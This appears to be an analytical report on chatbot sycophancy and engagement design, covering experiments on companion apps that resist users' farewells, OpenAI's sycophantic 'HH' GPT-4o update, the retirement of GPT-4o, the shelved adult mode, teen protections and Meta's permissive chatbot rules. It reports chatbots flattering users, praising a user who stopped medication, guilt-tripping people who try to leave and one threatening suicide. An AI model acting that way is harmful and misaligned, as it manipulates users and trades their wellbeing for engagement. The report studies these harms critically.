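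However, the researchers had told the other half of the participants' chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the comparison was not with a neutral chatbot. People may have preferred a flattering chatbot to a scolding one, and might have liked a fair-minded one just as much as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been right. Finally, participants only said that they would return, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

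*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies of 3,075 people. (The researchers published their plan before collecting data, so they could not choose their analysis afterward to suit the result.) One study randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them over time. The harm described in the title could reinforce itself, because people who find friends more tiring have another reason to return to the chatbot. But it concerns how conversations felt, and tiring conversations don't necessarily end a friendship.

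Repeated conversations may affect users more than any single chat. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and used how people said goodbye to the model as a sign of attachment. The adjustment affected goodbyes only among people who talked to the model repeatedly, and a single exposure had no effect a month later. If attachment builds through repeated conversations, experiments with one conversation, including those of Cheng and colleagues, will miss it.

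The effect was also strongest at moderate settings, so a company that tuned a chatbot's warmth by trial and error might end up with one that looked quite ordinary. People who were more distressed by being separated from the model were also more likely to want AI companionship in the future, but this is a correlation, and people who already wanted a companion may have become more attached.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

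Chatbot users often say goodbye instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to respond.

To test six companion apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving, in 374 of their 1,000 combined conversations (37%). The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the rate across all six was 31%.

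The definition of manipulation was broad. About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while in about 13% the character acted as if the user could not leave without its permission.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to quit it. The table combines results from both experiments.

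| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intent to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made participants more curious but did not make the conversation more enjoyable, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% answered politely, apparently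 to avoid being rude to a program. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, where a visit gets longer but the user gains nothing from the extra time.

Companies argue that people who feel manipulated will leave. The last column of the table supports this for the crude tactics, since pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit. But the hint kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to quit. A company that tested all five replies and tracked both session length and cancellations would keep the hint, which users hardly notice, and drop the replies they object to.

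The effects are easy to exaggerate. De Freitas and colleagues report up to fourteen times as much engagement, but the comparison is with people who got a neutral goodbye and wrote hardly anything more, so almost any response would look large. The software had also told participants that their time was up, so they had not decided to leave themselves. An extra 80 seconds of conversation is not in itself harmful, though it might harm somebody who loses sleep to it every night for a year. The experiments did not follow anyone for that long.

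Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed unwanted sexual content. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited people online, partly by contacting those who had posted about their experiences, so the sample can show that companions behave this way in real relationships, but not how often.

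### Why heavy users fare worse

The studies by OpenAI and MIT come closest to measuring the welfare of ordinary ChatGPT users. In both the survey of more than 4,000 people and the month-long trial with 981, the heaviest users fared worst. In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, spend less time with other people and depend more on the chatbot emotionally.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a type of chatbot and a type of conversation. Some participants typed and others spoke, and some had instructions to discuss personal matters while others did not. Each person chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a small daily minimum, so the randomization does not show that heavy use caused the outcomes found among heavy users.

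The same pattern can easily appear even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of them become heavy users because their evenings are empty, while only a tenth of the others do. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%), so heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely.

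Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, which removes part of the problem. But this doesn't account for changes during the trial, such as when someone's partner moves out in the second week and they become both lonelier and more talkative. The comparisons the trial did randomize showed small and mixed effects. For example, people told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chatted freely, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot.

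OpenAI could settle much of this by offering a daily limit to a random half of its heavy users and following both halves for several months. It would have to compare everyone offered the limit with everyone who wasn't, because people who accept a limit may differ from those who refuse. The social media experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite used a similar method, getting some people to stop for a while.

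Even if heavy use doesn't cause any of the loneliness, the correlation is useful to a company because lonely people are concentrated among the heaviest users, whom the company can already identify.

Some users report that they want to stop using chatbots and can't. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. Some of the writers were absorbed in role play, some in an artificial friend or partner, and others in asking question after question. Many described relapses and conflicts with the rest of their lives, which is consistent with behavioral addiction. Shen and colleagues also quote Character.AI, which told users on its account-deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared".

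These writers chose to post about a problem, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot started it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a real condition, because few studies document serious impairment.

There is also evidence of benefit. An earlier study led by De Freitas, which the farewell paper cites, found that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Participants talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomized trial in which companions took time and energy away from some people's human relationships. The same person might feel less lonely after a week with a companion and see less of her friends a few months later. A company that removed every warm or personal reply would probably make some lonely people worse off.

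### Audits of whole products

Experiments usually test one feature at a time, but users encounter all of a product's features together. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, therefore worked through five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) on clean phones. They followed a script from the first screen to canceling a paid subscription. After the first stage, two researchers separately noted every dark pattern they saw in each app.

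All five apps had a substantial number. The researchers counted 87 cases in which an app misled users, or hid or delayed information they needed. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat, and suggested similar characters whenever the user closed one. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games. These features are common in mobile games, but users of these apps may think of the character they chat with as a partner.

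An audit like this relies on the researchers' judgment that a feature works against users. Rauh and colleagues did not test whether HiWaifu's suggestions kept anyone in the app, or whether those who stayed regretted it. The farewell experiments make it plausible that such prompts keep people in the app, but a pop-up may affect users quite differently from a character's plea.

ChatGPT differs because OpenAI has made specific promises about protecting teenagers. On August 18, 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had just finished testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in October as the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The two rounds covered more than 4,000 prompts.

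ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised. But after the launch, it failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations where testers thought it should have, and some protections got worse. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

Alerts to parents also failed in many tests. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the seriousness of what a teenager writes. Waiting for a history would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis.

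The results on engagement were mixed. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots often use to prolong a conversation. Other invitations to keep talking remained, even when the simulated teenager was in crisis. Such an invitation is not necessarily a dark pattern, since crisis counselors also try to keep people on the line, but it is much more worrying when the chatbot doesn't mention anyone else who could help.

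OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. New accounts run by adults may indeed be unusual cases for a system that relies on past behavior. The comparison before and after the launch also can't separate the effects of the teen features from those of anything else OpenAI changed in those weeks. Because the testers wrote the prompts, a miss rate of one in four does not mean that ChatGPT fails a quarter of the real teenagers who need help. The institute takes money from industry, including some of the companies whose products it rates, but says it has full editorial independence.

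OpenAI's own tests had been more encouraging. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation into later ones. In tests that simulated high-risk situations across several conversations, the default model's rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of replies or from 60% to 90%.

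OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful user preference either way. This is evidence that some safety work does little to reduce a chatbot's appeal. But the notes are used only in rare conversations, so most users would never notice them, whereas making a chatbot less flattering would change a large share of its replies, including many that people enjoy. The test covered preferences in everyday chats and did not show whether people in distress came back less often after getting a more cautious answer.

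### What a product can reveal about motives

If a chatbot begs a user to stay, we can't tell why from the reply alone. A developer may have instructed it to discourage users from leaving. The company may have trained the model on conversation length or approval, and the pleading may be a side effect. The model may also be imitating clingy lovers in fiction, or playing a character that another user designed, as many characters on Character.AI are. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause of the behavior they found to future research.

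Rauh and colleagues use a definition under which a feature can be a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent". This makes sense for consumer protection, since the user loses the same amount of time whether or not the designer intended it. But it also means their count of dark patterns isn't evidence that anyone intended them.

Guessing companies' motives from such results can also lead to serious errors. Of the companies in these studies, only Chai had engineers who published their method for making conversations longer, and they wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical things to optimize. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any, so someone judging intentions by the audit would have suspected Chai less than most of the other companies.

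Flourish, the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, never tried to stop a user from leaving. This fits the theory that revenue drives manipulation, but Flourish is also the only one designed around mental health, which could explain the result instead. A single app isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

Evidence about motives has to come from inside the companies. The relevant facts are what employees knew about a feature's effects when they released it, what alternatives they had, and what reasons they gave for their choice.

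## How OpenAI chose between usage and caution in ChatGPT

OpenAI has the fullest public record of choices between usage and caution. The New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and OpenAI published its own review of the best-known mistake. The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and WIRED later added accounts from people inside the company. For several decisions between April 2025 and late 2026, these sources show who objected, which metric conflicted with the objection, and what OpenAI did.

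### How leaked evidence can mislead

This record is good evidence that particular events happened, but much weaker evidence of how often such events happen. Cautious choices usually go unreported, because when a company doesn't release a feature, nobody is hurt by it and no lawyer demands the company's emails.

Suppose OpenAI faced 100 choices between usage and caution, and chose caution in 80 of them. If outsiders learn of half of the 20 choices for usage but only one in twenty of the 80 for caution, they will know of 10 for usage and 4 for caution. They would conclude that OpenAI chose usage 71% of the time, when it did so 20% of the time.

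The bias can also run the other way. Some employees spoke to the Times with the company's approval, and OpenAI decides what goes into its own reviews. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Hindsight is also a problem. A tester who disliked a version that went wrong will remember saying so, but nobody counts the versions that testers disliked that turned out fine. The newspapers have their own interests too. The Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, while News Corp, which owns the Journal, licenses its content to OpenAI.

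### The update called HH

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidate versions, then took the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

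Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge whether it behaves as it should. A team member said HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25.

Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a report that when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about a day.

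The problem came from the stage of training that rewards good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that replies get separate scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and that the weight of each score shapes how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes its changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

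This can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. In this invented example, a frank answer gets a main score of 8 and a user approval score of 5, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9.

| Weight on users' approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 35% | 6.95 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If the weight starts at 20%, two engineers can separately add 15 points each and see no harm, but a model trained with both changes learns to flatter. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes to user feedback, memory and training data had each looked beneficial but may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

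The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. Its metrics were thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, and a model that has learned to win approval should do well on all of them. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy.

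OpenAI and the employees agree that some expert testers had doubts about the model, that users in the test liked it, and that OpenAI sided with the users. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Their accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its review that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

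Both accounts could be accurate if people discussed the problem in the channel but nobody formally objected to the launch over it. OpenAI concedes that staff had been talking about the risk in GPT-4o for a while. But a tester who complains that a model validates users too much is describing sycophancy, even without using the word.

The review also leaves out the daily return rate. It lists usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures and says that test users liked the model, but it doesn't mention that they came back more often with HH. The omission matters because misjudging what users enjoy is a measurement error, whereas shipping a model because it lifts a growth figure is a decision about priorities. Neither account shows how much the return rate counted compared with users' stated preferences, or names the person who decided. Georgetown's brief lists who authorized the release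 among its open questions.

OpenAI then restored a version from late March, called GG, which its review described as more balanced. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

HH was the default for only a few days, so it can explain little of the harm that reporters later documented. The versions that OpenAI considered good enough to restore deserve more attention than HH, which it withdrew. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on April 11, two weeks before HH came out.

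In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. A list of the launches it has blocked for this reason would do a lot to correct the bias in leaked evidence. Georgetown found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

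### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had studied heavy use with OpenAI also found a significant improvement, but noted that GPT-5 still faltered when people told it they felt addicted to chatbots.

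OpenAI had planned to remove 4o from ChatGPT. Some users said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and the company relented within a day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI announced that Plus subscribers could keep 4o and said it would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer older models.

Warmth was only part of the complaint. GPT-5 relied on a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question, and the router was broken for much of the first day. According to the post, this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also fixed the routing and raised usage limits to regain users' trust. OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought 4o back because some subscribers liked its warmth and others needed time to move creative work to a new model. We therefore can't use the backlash to measure how many users a safer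 model drives away.

Under the compromise, free users got the safer model, while subscribers could keep using the older one, 4o. This made commercial sense because the most upset users were also the most willing to pay. It also meant that people who had just said how much they depended on 4o could keep using it.

OpenAI nevertheless kept GPT-5 as the default and continued to make it safer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update that drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By the company's own measurements, the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, or 1.2 million. Publishing those numbers gave critics and plaintiffs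 useful material, so OpenAI probably did not do it to attract users.

### Code Orange and code red

That same month, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who spoke to the Times. He described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

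This message is the closest the record comes to an executive blaming a safer model for weak growth. But staff could have pursued the 5% target by fixing bugs or improving search. The target was also modest. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told staff in early 2026 that ChatGPT was once again growing by more than 10% a month. At that pace, 5% growth takes about two weeks. OpenAI had treated 5% over more than two months as an urgent goal, which suggests that growth had slowed sharply.

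OpenAI employees told The Information that big upgrades used to make usage surge, but that the latest gains in intelligence didn't seem to matter to most people. That gave the company more reason to work on speed and on personality, which had been the problem with the April update.

In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Staff were to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, especially through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that these signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make 4o sycophantic. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it, since it had significantly raised daily active users on internal dashboards.

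This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had promised in the spring. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future. Still, a company can safely use more feedback if it also measures and penalizes flattery. In the restaurant example, suppose a new sycophancy test lowers the main score of the flattering answer from 5 to 3. The frank answer then wins by 6.5 to 6, even when users' approval counts for half.

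OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. So the December order was less reckless than the same order would have been in April. Outsiders can't tell whether the company set the penalty high enough.

That December, OpenAI also rolled back ChatGPT's model router for most users, a decision that shows how much daily use mattered, although it concerned the quality of answers more than safety. The router had been sending more questions from free users to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's model router system for most users* (2025), a repost of a WIRED story, these models' share of free users' use rose from under 1% to 7%. A source told WIRED that this reduced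 daily active users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the drop to the models' slowness, since they can take minutes to answer. That fits the experiments at Chai, where a delay of a second or two shortened conversations.

OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to its cheapest plan, citing their feedback. The company also had a financial reason to withdraw it, because reasoning models cost more to run.

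OpenAI's growth campaign missed the company's larger goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and the rate at which subscribers left remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The plan for adult content

OpenAI employees disagreed about sexual chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many Replika users fell in love with their companions and exchanged sexual messages with them. Some OpenAI employees considered this too risky for people in a fragile state, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some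 harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults from December, saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. When critics objected, he answered that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to R-rated films, with protection for minors and leeway for adults (Fortune, 2025). He has a point, since adults can buy erotic novels without anyone checking their state of mind, and a ban treats all of them as at risk.

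Altman also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes. The announcement surprised his own staff and came only hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing.

OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members warned against the plan. They thought erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it planned to go ahead.

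Employees raised concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content, and users withdrawing from real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after objecting to the plan for ChatGPT's adult mode. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax* reports that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

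The age check was the most concrete problem. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software that at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have given about 12 million of them access to erotica, though many would never have looked for it. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none is foolproof. It could have made the software stricter, but then the software would have mistaken more of the adults the feature was meant for as minors.

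OpenAI delayed the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March to work on things that mattered to more users. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Details emerge about OpenAI's adult mode*, the company said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time".

Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which follows a Financial Times report, says that models engineers had trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it would first conduct long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional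 attachment. In September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), adult mode had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied.

OpenAI chose caution, but probably not because of the advisers alone. They objected in January, and work on the feature continued. OpenAI gave it up two months later, after engineers had struggled to build it and investors had questioned whether it was worth the trouble. By then the company also expected to pay for more of the harm itself, and that same week it told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. The advisers' warnings may have added to the investors' worries, so we can't tell from the timing how much each group contributed.

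### Retiring GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13. It said that newer models now offered warmth and more choice of personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose 4o each day. It did not mention safety as a reason.

*Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in To Vima, reports that officials gave an additional reason in internal meetings. They said the company had found it difficult to contain 4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. The leak makes OpenAI look more cautious than its announcement did, which is unusual. OpenAI may have avoided calling the model dangerous in public because it faced lawsuits over it.

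People involved in training GPT-4o said that colleagues credited it with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI had little usage left to lose by removing it, though the 0.1% of users who still chose it could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had helped shrink that number by limiting 4o to subscribers, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The retirement is therefore weak evidence of how much growth OpenAI would sacrifice for safety. Removing 4o in May 2025, when it was the default, would have put much more usage at risk.

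It is also unclear how much more harmful 4o was than other models. The Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, has collected 300 cases of delusions linked to them and says that 4o figures in most. But far more people had used 4o than most rival models, so it would probably appear in most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous per user. The lawsuits, 13 of which a California judge had just consolidated, have a similar limitation. Plaintiffs' lawyers credited the suits with forcing the company to act.

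Some users believed 4o had saved them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says it talked him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the model's removal, including one that demanded Altman's retirement instead. Neither accounts like Estrella's nor the reports of delusions show what would have happened with another model. Still, removing a warm chatbot can hurt users as well as its maker.

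OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to software developers. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes some people's attempts to recreate it for themselves. OpenAI's decision therefore protected casual users better than the most devoted ones.

### The teen version

OpenAI's clearest later choice for caution was ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026. In *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, Bonifacic (2026) reports that the company would try to enroll all young users automatically. Automatic enrollment protects many more teenagers than a setting that parents have to find and turn on, but it also puts more usage at risk. OpenAI also promised that the teen version would behave less like a friend, the quality that had made 4o so popular. However,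 the Youth AI Safety Institute found that several of the protections failed in testing, so the product was less cautious in practice than OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's commercial priorities had also shifted by then. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to catch up with Anthropic, which had pulled ahead with tools for programmers, and winding down consumer projects such as its video app, Sora. When growth depends more on business customers, losing some late-night conversations with teenagers hurts it less.

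### Which way the decisions went

The table includes eight decisions about ChatGPT. It leaves out the break with Replika, which came before ChatGPT, and the router, where safety was not the main issue.

| Decision | First choice | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release HH (April 2025) | Usage | Caution: withdrawn within days |
| Restore GG instead of an older version (April 2025) | Capability | Caution: GPT-5 replaced 4o as the default in August 2025 |
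| Make GPT-5 the default (August 2025) | Caution | Caution, with friendlier settings |
| Bring back 4o for subscribers (August 2025) | Usage | Caution: retired in February 2026 |
| Improve replies to people in distress (October 2025) | Caution | Caution |
| Code Orange, then more use of feedback (October–December 2025) | Usage | Usage |
| Allow adult content (October 2025) | Usage | Caution: shelved in March 2026 |
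| Enroll teenagers in a stricter version (August 2026) | Caution | Caution |

OpenAI initially chose caution in three of the eight cases and ended up choosing it in seven. The second figure overstates the company's caution because people kept using the models during long delays. OpenAI took more than three months to replace the model it restored in April 2025, and six months to retire 4o after bringing it back. The figure of three is probably too low, since quiet decisions in favor of caution are less likely to become public. Both totals also depend on how one divides the events. Treating the removal, return and retirement of 4o as a single case would leave one fewer choice in favor of usage.

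With HH, the return of 4o and the adult plan, OpenAI had evidence of demand, or at least expected it, before it could measure harm well. It changed course after each decision became embarrassing, legally risky or unprofitable. Two of the three choices that were cautious from the start required relatively little sacrifice. The October update changed replies that most users never see, and the teen version covered a group that courts and legislators were already watching.

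GPT-5 is the best counterexample to the claim that chatbot companies always choose growth over safety when the two conflict. The head of ChatGPT believed that the safer model wasn't connecting with users while he was trying to raise daily use. OpenAI still kept GPT-5 as the default and tried to make its successors warmer.

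## How Meta, Character.AI and xAI made the same choice

OpenAI's record might reflect its own managers more than the pressures of the business. Comparing it with Meta, Character.AI and xAI helps test this, because the companies earn money in different ways and answer to different people. All three released chatbots that flirted with users or played their lovers, and all three tightened their rules after outsiders objected. The evidence is uneven. Meta's employees put their objections in writing, and a lawsuit made some of those objections public. Much of the case against Character.AI has yet to be proven, and xAI's actions are easier to establish than its reasons.

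### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*). The document is more than 200 pages long and defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards.

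The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as physically attractive, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They included a note that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. Still, a contractor who checks replies against these rules has no reason to mark down permitted ones, so the chatbot may learn to produce them.

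Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced the policy inconsistently. The company declined to show Reuters the revised document.

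This may have been an error, since a lawyer can sign off on 200 pages without reading every example. But an error would more easily explain a stray sentence than several worked examples with a separate limit for children under 13, because somebody had to think about where to set that limit.

The same document required the chatbot to refuse two kinds of sexual image of Taylor Swift and to answer a third request with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Swift can afford lawyers and would attract headlines, whereas a child in a private chat usually has neither. In the first economic model, Meta could expect to pay for much more of the harm to Swift. That may be why its rules protected her better, although different teams could also have written the two parts.

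The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages, so the problem wasn't limited to the written rules for staff. Neither that report nor the one on the rules measured how common it was.

### Who objected inside Meta

In January 2026, New Mexico published some of the employee messages it had obtained in its lawsuit against Meta. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a news story from that month reposted by LexisNexis, quotes several. Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024. In January of that year, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under the age of 18. Sinha did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it.

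Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, objected more broadly that sexual conversations could become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this advice. According to a February 2024 message, he thought companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and framed around choice and non-censorship, and he wanted to allow adults racier conversations.

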